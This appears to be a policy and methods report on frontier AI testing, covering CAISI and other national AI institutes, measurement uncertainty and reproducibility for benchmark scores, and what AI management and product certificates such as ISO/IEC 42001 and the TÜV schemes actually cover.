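On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave an important part of frontier testing to security agencies. Under the procedure described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national security officials develops a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models up to 30 days before the developers release them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

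The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. Ordinary conformity assessment separates those jobs. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. So even these critics of the order would have NIST write the public rules and leave the secret tests to others.

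A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about the reported pause, and his office released the letter on 30 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd credited NIST's experts with becoming a trusted resource for American developers by working with the leading labs.

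The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the pause was not complete. Both covered Chinese models, which the Action Plan tells CAISI to write about. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and by November the Associated Press (AP) was reporting that the centre no longer published its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared this would let politics or industry influence the findings, while other people thought it might bring the centre more attention and money.

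The centre has continued to publish methods. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks and the first from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In late November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sets a deadline of 22 February. This is normal work for a metrology institute, but the public cannot learn from it how dangerous any particular American model is.

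### Why Britain, France and Germany chose differently

Britain's AISI belongs to the science ministry and grew out of a taskforce that the government created in 2023. The taskforce called itself a start-up inside government and set out to recruit AI researchers quickly. The government therefore chose a new body for speed and talent, which does not imply that it doubted NPL's ability. Its spending still shows its priorities. The Associated Press comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year for AISI, roughly 20 times what NPL receives for its new AI centre.

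AISI publishes results under its own name. In July 2026 it reported testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on simulated networks. CAISI runs the same kinds of test, although it is part of a metrology institute and AISI is not.

France formed INESIA from expertise it already had, and the institute's mix of test methods and cybersecurity suits the range of questions about a frontier model quite well. Its weakness is that each member also has other work.

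In Germany, the National Security Council made the decision, which suggests that officials saw frontier testing more as a security matter than as a branch of product testing. The TÜV-Verband, which represents the TÜV testing companies, welcomed the new institute as an important signal for Germany and asked for close links between research and practice. Its members sell tests and certificates, so they would benefit if the institute passed work or methods to them.

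### What a metrology host adds

NIST has no model to sell, and it has long experience of stating how uncertain a result is. CAISI's reports show some good measurement practices. Before testing GLM-5.2, the team reproduced two of the developer's own scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also disclosed that the model's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt the developer recommended. Keller and colleagues go further and ask whether benchmarks have construct validity, meaning whether they measure the ability they are supposed to. They warn that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what was measured.

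It is harder to show that CAISI needed NIST for any of this. CAISI ran its GLM-5.2 tests with Inspect, a software tool from AISI, and took ExploitBench from a university. Good statisticians can work in either kind of institute. NIST's more distinctive advantage is its connection to standards, because laboratories and certifiers can adopt its published guidance in their methods.

It is fair to criticize that standards work as slow, but not CAISI's testing. CAISI reported on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release and on Kimi K3 about one week after. The draft guidance on uplift has a 90-day comment period, while GLM-5.2 led open-weight models in cyber tasks for only 30 days before Kimi K3 overtook it.

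Secrecy and pay are more serious problems. A public measurement institute works best when outsiders can inspect its methods, but a detailed test for weapons or hacking can help an attacker. CAISI already keeps some benchmarks private, but the June order shows that the White House preferred the NSA for classified cyber work. Frontier developers can also easily outbid a government laboratory for staff, and the centre can do little about this on $10 million a year.

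NIST's reputation did not protect the centre from political change either. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the administration for weakening the agencies it now needs to oversee AI. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and a new institute inside any ministry would face similar pressure. British ministers, for example, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. LNE earns most of its income from customers, so it is less exposed to pressure from ministers but more exposed to pressure from clients. A legal duty to publish results or a fixed term for the director would give better protection, and a government could apply either safeguard to a metrology institute or a new body.

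## Can a model evaluation be reported like a measurement?

A laboratory can report a benchmark score in the same form as a temperature, with a defined quantity, a stated uncertainty and a level of confidence. The score is then a proper measurement of how one model performed under one procedure. It is much harder to call the score a measurement of "cyber capability", which has no unit and no reference that laboratories can calibrate against.

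### What should come with a score

*An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) gives the standard form of a result as Y = y ± U, the measured value plus or minus its uncertainty, and calls a result without an uncertainty statement incomplete. Keller and colleagues report that some presentations of AI benchmark results omit error bars, which makes those results incomplete by this standard.

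Before working out an uncertainty, the tester has to define the quantity being measured, called the measurand. "Hacking ability" is too vague. A usable definition might be the average share of 200 named tasks that a particular version of a model solves in one attempt, with a given prompt, set of tools and limit on output length.

Changing any part of that definition can greatly change the number. Suppose a model solves a certain task on 30% of its attempts. If the tester counts the task as solved when any one of ten independent attempts succeeds, the pass probability is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The 30% figure is more useful to a company that wants dependable software, while the 97% figure is more useful to one worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

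In tests of AI agents, the score also depends on the scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and helps it recover from errors. Stanford AIMS Lab, a group working on AI measurement, points out that an estimate of the model's "ability" then partly reflects the scaffold.

Metrologists also distinguish two kinds of agreement. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories do the test with their own staff and equipment. A laboratory can have excellent repeatability and still disagree with other laboratories, because repetition reduces only random errors. A systematic error, such as a mistake in the answer key, pushes every result in the same direction no matter how many times the test is run.

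### An uncertainty budget for a score of 60%

An uncertainty budget lists the sources of error and how much each contributes. Independent sources combine by the same rule as the thermometer's errors:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

Take an invented example in which a model attempts 200 tasks five times each and succeeds in 60% of the 1,000 attempts. Each attempt scores 1 or 0, so the variance of a single outcome is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose that 0.18 of this comes from differences between tasks, some of which the model finds easier than others, and 0.06 comes from luck between runs of the same task. There are 200 tasks but 1,000 runs, so

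variance of the mean = 0.18/200 + 0.06/1,000 = 0.00096

The square root gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. A tester who treated the 1,000 runs as 1,000 separate tasks would get 1.5 points, about half the correct figure.

A second laboratory would probably choose different prompts and tools. If these differences add a standard deviation of 4 points, the combined uncertainty is √(3.1² + 4²), or 5.1 points. The laboratory should then report 60% ± 10 points, where the margin is two standard deviations.

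| Source of error | Standard uncertainty | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 3.0 points | 35% |
| Luck between runs | 0.8 points | 2% |
| Differences between laboratories | 4.0 points | 63% |
| Combined | 5.1 points | 100% |

Running every task 50 times instead of five would cost ten times as much but reduce the combined figure only from 5.06 to 5.01 points. Spreading the original 1,000 attempts over 1,000 different tasks would reduce it to 4.3. If four laboratories each tested the original 200 tasks and averaged their results, it would fall to about 3.6.

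The uncertainty can affect a decision. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 65%. If the errors are roughly normal, a model measured at 60% has about a one in six chance of a true score above 65%. A laboratory that left out the differences between laboratories would estimate that chance at about one in twenty.

Comparing two models is easier than giving an exact score for either. If both attempt the same tasks in the same laboratory, an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so part of the error cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. Some error remains because a prompt that suits one model may not suit the other.

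### Three institutes test the same model

The 4-point figure in the example is realistic, judging by a small international test in 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They chose well-known public benchmarks because they were more interested in comparing their methods than in the model.

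On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the Singaporean team initially got 89.9%, the British team 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and output logs and traced the gap to two technical details: how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how much text it let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the standard deviation between the three teams' scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

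The disagreement on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, was of a different kind. On a scale that combines two kinds of accuracy, the British team scored the model at 73.3 ± 0.4, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7 ± 0.3. The teams had prompted the model differently, and none had made a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and put extra work into the prompt, while the others used basic instructions.

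These three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Three laboratories are far too few to estimate it well, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 30 points. But the British and American scores differed by 9.4 points, and each team had stated an uncertainty of less than half a point. Those uncertainties evidently left out the effect of the choice of prompt. By comparison, the unexplained 2.6-point gap between the two published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 looks fairly ordinary.

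The SQuAD2.0 result also shows a weakness in reporting scores with a ± range. A calibration laboratory may be as likely to read too high as too low, so a symmetrical range is reasonable there, but poor elicitation mostly makes a model look less able than it is. The highest properly obtained score is therefore a better estimate of what a skilled attacker could get out of a model than the average of three laboratories' scores, though even the highest score may be too low. For dangerous capabilities, a tester should present the score as a lower limit on what the model can do and state the uncertainty in that limit.

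### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

NIST published guidance on the statistics in February 2026 as AI 800-3. NIST's summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar questions from which they could have been drawn.

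In the invented example, the laboratory could report a benchmark accuracy of 60% ± 1.5 points. Benchmark accuracy concerns only the 200 tasks, so the choice of tasks adds no error and only random variation between runs remains. For generalized accuracy, the laboratory would have to report 60% ± 6.2 points. Neither margin allows for differences between laboratories. Someone who wants to know whether a model can break into real networks needs the generalized figure, because those networks are not in the benchmark.

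NIST applied its methods to 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. Some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A developer could then correctly say that its model scored higher than another on the benchmark while having little evidence that it would do so on a new set of questions.

The report favours generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. They estimate the abilities of AI systems and the difficulty of test questions together, as does the item response theory that CAISI used for DeepSeek. They usually give narrower uncertainty ranges than simple averaging but require more assumptions about the data. Evaluators can check some of those assumptions, and a failed check may reveal a badly designed benchmark.

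The technique also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged roughly 83% both on a set of word problems about tables of penguins and on a set of logic problems, but they were more consistent on each penguin question than on each logic question. Two agents could likewise have the same 60% average if one solved the same 60% of tasks every time and the other solved every task three times out of five. A hospital could plan around the first agent much more easily. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's other new document, is about agent reliability.

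### Rules for running the test

NIST's draft AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance that takes evaluators through choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft from 30 January to 31 March 2026. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective but considers them useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money.

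*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, came out earlier and has a wider scope, which includes studies of uplift. It groups its suggestions under internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it comes from what the tester meant to test and not from a fault in the setup, and external validity if it holds outside the test. The paper borrows practices from psychology, economics and biology as well as machine learning, and arranges them by stage: design, implementation, execution and documentation.

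The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate the same three qualities, so these terms from research methods now have some legal weight. RAND wrote partly for developers whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most detailed advice for outside testers. AISI belongs to the network, and the guidance builds on NIST's draft. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, run several trials per task, report uncertainty and keep full logs. It also advises them to record which company hosted the model, because the same model can have different settings and materially different capabilities on different hosts. Even with the randomness setting at zero,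 the way a host groups requests can change a model's answers.

The network considers adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score an especially common and serious mistake. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% unseen until the end, though it says a very large benchmark would not need so many for adjustments. This split prevents an inflated score but makes the result less precise. If the laboratory in the worked example kept a quarter of its 200 tasks for the final test, its standard error would double to 6.2 points. With the differences between laboratories included, the result would be 60% ± 15. Small specialist benchmarks, which are common in dangerous fields, would lose the most precision.

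The guidance mainly covers automated tests of capability, which leaves out most of what people want to know about a frontier model. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, behavioural tendencies, studies of human uplift, the special difficulties of testing agents, or the interpretation of results. A new testing company could therefore follow all of the guidance and still not know whether a model was safe to release.

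### Joint tests of agents

The network's second joint test, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the test, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

The third and largest exercise moved on to agents and had two strands (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models as agents in nine languages, and Britain led the strand on hacking.

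In the fraud strand, defining a pass took work. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, but failed if it refused a harmless one. The participants advise settling borderline cases in advance, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. If two laboratories settle these cases differently, their scores will differ however carefully they run the software.

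The testers also tried using other models as judges. UK AISI's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that one judge disagreed with human assessors on about 23% of cases and the other on about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans, so the error is largely systematic. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of failed answers and makes no mistakes in the other direction, a true score of 60% becomes 64%, and more runs won't correct it. The remedy resembles calibration. People grade a sample of the answers, and the laboratory uses the difference between their grades and the judge's to correct the rest.

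For the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 40 difficult security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They first ran the same baseline so that their setups matched. Each then changed one setting at a time, such as the prompt, the available tools or the number of attempts. This design is good for finding which settings affect a score, but less useful for estimating how far independent laboratories would disagree if they hadn't aligned their setups first.

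Most of the changes had little effect. Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were hardly better than five. Similarly, doubling the runs per task in the worked example reduces the laboratory's own standard error only from 3.10 to 3.05 points. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million (tokens are the pieces of words that models process) produced almost no extra successes. One of the models often used up its tokens without getting closer to a solution.

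The effect of prompts is less settled. The main statistical analysis found no significant effect, yet one model's average on Intercode fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with a prompt that included an example. UK AISI acknowledges that the exercise had few models, few variations and limited statistical power, so it could easily have missed effects of several points. The agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, and a stronger model might have found a way around them.

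The two published accounts conflict on one of the main findings. Seah and colleagues say that Model E got worse as the randomness setting rose while Model F did not, but UK AISI reports the reverse in its summary. Somebody probably swapped the labels. An uncertainty budget doesn't cover this kind of error, which is one reason testing laboratories have a second person check reports before issuing them.

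### A precise score for the wrong thing

A small uncertainty does not show construct validity, since a benchmark, like a forehead thermometer, can measure the wrong property very precisely.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* uses the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The score is good evidence that the system can solve such problems. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert may well be true, but it needs further evidence, because expert reasoning also takes other abilities, such as adaptability and common sense.

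A hacking benchmark made up of separate puzzles might not test the patience and stealth needed to attack a defended company. It might also reward something irrelevant, such as having seen the solutions during training. These errors can go in opposite directions, and the tester can include them in the uncertainty budget only with other evidence about their size.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes validation as assembling several kinds of evidence for an intended interpretation of test results, so one more statistic would not be enough. For a hacking test, experts could check whether the tasks cover the main steps of real attacks, and testers could then check whether the scores predict success in a more realistic exercise.

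The assessment of Kimi K3 provides a little evidence of this kind. The model did better than GLM-5.2 and worse than the strongest American models on both ExploitBench and the simulated company network. That is encouraging, but the two tests would produce the same three-way ranking by chance one time in six. Showing that the short test predicts the outcome of real attacks would require testing many more models and using networks with active defenders.

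NIST's analysis also gives a reason not to rely on human intuition about difficulty. On one set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A model that can solve "expert" tasks may therefore fail at ones that people consider easier, and a task's label is weak evidence of the ability a model needs to solve it.

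### Nothing for traceability to end in

A thermometer's chain of calibrations ends in a physical state that any laboratory can reproduce. When a laboratory reports a model's score on a hacking benchmark, it can document the model version, software and tasks, and another laboratory can check each of them. But the chain ends in a benchmark that somebody chose, not in a physical reference.

In the third joint test, Model E solved about 67% of the Intercode tasks and 10% of the Cybench tasks, although both benchmarks consist of security puzzles. Neither figure is the model's "true" cyber capability, and no formula converts one to the other as it would Celsius to Fahrenheit. This illustrates Delaborde's 2024 objection that AI has accepted metrics but no units.

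Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI has no general theory of measurement, so researchers produce results that others often can't compare or combine. Such a theory would specify which relations between AI systems are real and which numbers can represent them.

To give every model a single number for capability, we must be able to compare any two models. The comparisons must also be consistent, so if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. If one model is better at finding software flaws and another is better at moving through a network, we cannot rank them overall until somebody decides how much each skill counts. CAISI made such a decision when it gave five subjects equal weight in its comparison of DeepSeek with American models.

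The type of scale also limits what a tester can say. A leaderboard only ranks models. Scores from item response theory can give meaningful differences if the statistical model fits the data, but their zero point is arbitrary. A tester can therefore use CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to describe the gap between them, but not to say that one is some percentage more capable. Energy use and training time have true zeros, so their ratios are meaningful. They are also the parts of AI that metrology institutes can already measure in ordinary units.

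Perrier's paper is a short outline of a research programme. It does not supply a unit for cyber capability or show that one is possible. In a draft on its AI measurement work, NIST said it does not believe a single meaningful metric could measure all of AI. Basic work on uncertainty also remains to be done. In its report on ARIA, a pilot that combines several kinds of test data, NIST said it was still developing ways to capture uncertainty and carry it through the calculation.

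### Exam scores and octane numbers

Psychologists faced much the same objection long before AI researchers. Reading ability has no unit, but schools still compare pupils who sat different exams. Examiners can put two exams on one scale by including some of the same questions in both. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* points to psychometrics, the theory of mental testing and the source of item response theory, as a guide for measuring AI.

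The reply is reasonable, and Perrier accepts much of it, since psychometrics is part of the proposed theory. But the comparison is weaker for AI. Exam boards can study thousands of pupils whose minds work in broadly similar ways. There are far fewer frontier models, and many share training methods. A new model may also solve the questions in a way that no earlier one did, so a scale that fitted earlier models may not fit it.

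Engineers have another answer, which is to agree on a procedure and let it define the quantity. Petrol's octane number is defined this way. A laboratory runs the fuel in a standard test engine and finds the mixture of two pure reference fuels that knocks to the same degree. If that mixture contains 95% iso-octane, the petrol's octane number is 95. A second standard procedure, with harsher engine conditions, often gives a number about ten lower for the same petrol. The two numbers don't conflict, because the supplier states which method was used. The hardness of metals is also defined by a procedure. A machine presses a point into the metal under a fixed force, and laboratories check their machines on reference blocks of known hardness.

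AI testers also don't need to wait for a complete theory. People used mercury thermometers for more than a century before Kelvin proposed an absolute temperature scale in 1848. But they could check their thermometers against melting ice and boiling water, and AI testers would need an equivalent.

An open model could serve as the reference, because its weights stay the same and any laboratory with enough computing power can run it. Piano describes a similar method from precision engineering. The laboratory first measures an object of known size that resembles the part it wants to test, using the same machine and procedure, then uses the error to judge its measurement of the part. An AI laboratory could likewise test the reference model first, compare its score with an agreed value and investigate any large difference before testing the new model. The three institutes did something close to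 this with Llama when they tracked down the faults in their arithmetic test.

The reference model has to resemble the model being tested. A 2024 model that answers school arithmetic questions would be little help in checking whether a laboratory had set up a 20-hour simulated attack correctly. An open model such as GLM-5.2 would be a better reference for hacking tests in 2026, but laboratories would have to replace it every year or so and test the old and new references side by side to keep results comparable.

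Unlike reference fuels, test tasks can also become less reliable once they are public, because they can end up in a model's training data. Keeping the tasks secret prevents this but makes it harder for a second laboratory to reproduce the result. In NIST's blind tests, for example, participants have to trust one laboratory's setup. A small group of laboratories could share secret tasks under a confidentiality agreement and test the same reference model, which would at least show how much their results differ.

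Such an arrangement would probably need a separate procedure for each subject. NIST (2026) takes a similar view in its draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which organisations adapt to their own uses of AI because requirements and methods differ so much between fields. A laboratory could then report that a model scored 60% ± 10 points on version 2 of a named hacking procedure, with its filters off and a stated scaffold, and other laboratories could check the claim. Octane numbers are useful to drivers because engineers have also established how they relate to knocking in ordinary engines. Similar work on hacking scores has barely begun.

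## What does an AI certificate certify?

A certifier can confirm that a company manages AI in an orderly way, that a particular AI system meets requirements in a stated use, or that a trained model has passed technical tests. Sellers use the term "AI certificate" for all three, although they rest on different evidence. The certificates that frontier developers advertise cover management, and auditors issue them without testing the model.

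| What the certifier assesses | Main evidence | Why an applicant might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A management system | Policies, records and interviews with staff | The company skipped its own risk assessments |
| An AI system in a stated use | Documents, site visits and sometimes tests | Nobody checks the system's advice before acting on it |
| A trained model | Test results on independently chosen data | The results are too weak to show that the model reaches the required accuracy |

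The last two overlap, since a certifier also needs to know the intended use before choosing test data for a model.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its audits

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists leadership, risk management, operational controls and performance evaluation among the areas the standard covers. A software developer can apply for certification, and so can a bank that only uses other companies' AI.

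The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum score on a hacking test. The organisation sets its own risk criteria, assesses its AI against them and chooses controls. It then writes a statement of applicability, listing which of the standard's controls it uses and explaining why it leaves out the others.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, splits the first audit into two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the organisation's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage two. In stage two, they normally visit its premises, interview staff and look for evidence that people follow the written procedures.

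Auditors check a sample of the records. Suppose a company carried out 40 AI risk assessments last year and did four of them badly. An auditor who picks six at random has about an even chance of missing all four. A good auditor would improve those odds by choosing the riskiest projects, but would still not see everything.

The company has to correct any serious failures before it receives the certificate. Auditors return at least once a year to check a smaller sample, and they repeat the full audit every third year.

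Explore Agentic, an anonymous guide, estimates that certification takes six to twelve months, including preparation. IBM reports that the American certifier Schellman took under three months to certify the management of IBM's Granite models and found no failures. IBM attributes this to its mature governance, but another possible explanation is that the requirements are fairly easy to meet. One company's clean audit cannot show which explanation is right. The share of applicants that fail would be more informative.

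ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for certifiers. They cover auditors' competence, the calculation of audit time and the contents of certification documents, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, another anonymous guide. Without the rules on audit time, a certifier competing for customers could offer a lower price by sending one auditor for two days where a competitor would send two for a week. An auditor who follows all these rules still audits a management system and does not have to run the company's model.

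### Who accredited BSI, and when

BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that UKAS had accredited it to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It already had accreditation from the Dutch body, RvA. BSI was the first certifier UKAS accredited for this standard, but according to IBM, the American accreditation body ANAB had recognised Schellman in 2024. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), dated 27 January, nevertheless called BSI's UKAS accreditation the world's first of this kind.

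UKAS ran a pilot in which its assessors watched certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. It named seven certifiers that were nearing accreditation and 12 more in a second group. One of the seven, ISOQAR, had its accreditation by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation for AI management* (2026). BSI added accreditation from ANAB in the same month (BSI, 2026).

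BSI warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors. It sells accredited audits, so it has an interest in saying this, but buyers still have good reason to check whether an auditor is accredited. Accreditation doesn't extend what the certificate covers. UKAS describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe", but an audit of procedures can't support a claim that strong.

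### Certificates held by frontier developers

Anthropic (2025) announced in January that it had accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its AI management system. It described the certification as independent validation of a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. This description is fair because it refers to the framework and does not claim that the auditors found Claude safe. Anthropic also has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025).

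The scope printed on each certificate states which activities, products or sites the auditors covered. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 on a support page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and covers consumer products on another page. Customers can request the documents through its Trust Portal. A scope worded "development and provision of AI models" would include the teams that train a model and test it for dangerous capabilities, while "provision of a programming interface" might leave them out.

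Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as the products its certificate covers. The company also has certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes models from OpenAI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. An audit of how Microsoft manages that service would provide little information about how OpenAI trained those models.

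Sources conflict on whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists three security and privacy audit programmes for its enterprise products but does not list ISO/IEC 42001. However, stackposture, a third-party website that tracks companies' certificates, recorded an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for OpenAI in June. Both could be right if the certificate covers something other than those products. OpenAI's own page is the better source for what a business customer can rely on.

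Most of these descriptions cover products that customers buy, so a reader interested in safety would want to know whether the scope also includes the developer's internal use of its models.

### The joint TÜV programme

Germany's TÜV companies have developed a certificate for individual AI systems. In a press release of 7 September 2026, *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*, TÜV-Verband promised it for the end of the year. By 26 November the companies planned to start regular operation in 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*.

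TÜV AI.Lab, which the TÜV companies founded in 2023, designed the procedures. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes three modules that customers can choose separately:

- AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category.
- AI Risk Coverage looks at the risks of a specific use, and assessors check through documents and site visits how the provider limits them.
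- AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system copes with unexpected inputs.

If a police force uses a program to transcribe interviews, an assessor working under the AI Risk Coverage module might ask what happens when the program gets a word wrong, then visit a station to see whether officers actually compare transcripts with the recordings. Under the AI Assurance module, the assessor could also test the program on noisy recordings and measure its errors. The TÜV logo alone doesn't show which of these checks took place, so the certificate has to name the module.

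The programme had three pilot partners: the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege ("Pflege" means nursing care). TÜV-Verband called the pilot successful. Hesse says the experience will shape the final criteria but reports no findings, such as how many faults the assessors found or whether any partner failed. Without such findings, the pilot is not yet evidence that the assessors can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

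TÜV-Verband also points to public demand. In its survey of 1,009 people, 73% considered voluntary certification by independent bodies important. Asked whom they trusted to check AI safety, 55% chose independent testing organisations and 6% chose manufacturers, according to *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. TÜV-Verband represents testing organisations, but a gap that wide probably reflects a real preference. It is less certain that companies will pay for the service, since the AI business LNE expected in France was slow to arrive.

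Individual TÜV companies already sell their own marks. TÜV SÜD has one for low-risk AI. The mark's first uses include software that saves energy when opening sliding doors, and driverless vehicles that move goods around warehouses. TÜV Saar's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) sets out a check that draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. Assessors first establish that the product is an AI system and that the law does not prohibit its use.

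A tester can make a reasonable list of what might happen at a sliding door. A nursing assistant built on a general-purpose model is harder to test, but the certifier can still focus on its advice about care. A pass applies only to that product, with its instructions, filters and human checks. The same model might help write malware in another product. The TÜV companies treat frontier models separately, in proposals such as TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*.

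### TÜV Austria's test of a trained model

TÜV Austria puts more weight on statistical testing. It began developing its Trusted AI scheme in 2019 with the machine learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presents a first version, limited to supervised learning and to uses where errors would do little harm. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) describes the certificate as the only one then on the market that covered both the development and the quality of the finished product.

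In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples that come with correct answers, such as photographs of metal parts labelled "scratched" or "intact". TÜV Austria says it started with these models because industry already uses them widely, their tasks are clearly defined and testers can validate them formally. A tester can compare each output with the right answer, as LNE does with a reference transcript.

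It is less clear how this limit applies to language models. In the main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word, and the text itself supplies the correct one. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the method as a variant of supervised learning. But customers buy a chatbot for good answers rather than accurate next-word prediction, and many questions have more than one good answer.

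The 2025 paper sets out the scheme's second edition. Before any testing, the developer has to define the application domain, meaning the situations in which the system will work. The definition has three parts:

1. the intended use and operating conditions;
2. the technical requirements for inputs, such as the resolution and lighting of a photograph;
3. the procedure for drawing independent test samples from that domain.

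The same model can score differently depending on how the test data are sampled. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a factory where 80% of the painted parts are blue and 20% are red. A program that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly would score about 80% on a random sample, but 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. The first figure is useful to a manager who wants to know the overall error rate, and the second is a useful warning to a customer who orders mainly red parts.

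Even with a written definition, people can disagree about what belongs in the domain. To settle this, the paper borrows a test from product liability law, which is how an average informed user would understand the description. This is sensible for metal parts because engineers would mostly agree on what the factory makes.

As in LNE's transcription tests, the test data must be independent of the training data, and developers should not be able to inspect the test data. TÜV Austria's auditors have found frames from the same video in both the training and test sets. Some developers planned to sell their system across Europe but tested it only on data from German-speaking countries. Others used image filters to imitate conditions they had never photographed.

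The developer then sets minimum performance requirements, based on the system's purpose, the law and a risk analysis. The program must score above the minimum in the test, because a weak program can reach it by chance. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90% and the program classifies 94 of 100 parts correctly. If its true accuracy were exactly 90%, it would do at least this well 11.7% of the time. The paper's example allows a risk of 5%, so the program does not pass. With 188 correct out of 200, the score is still 94%, but the chance of such a result falls to 3.2%, and the program passes. On 100 parts, it would have needed 96 correct.

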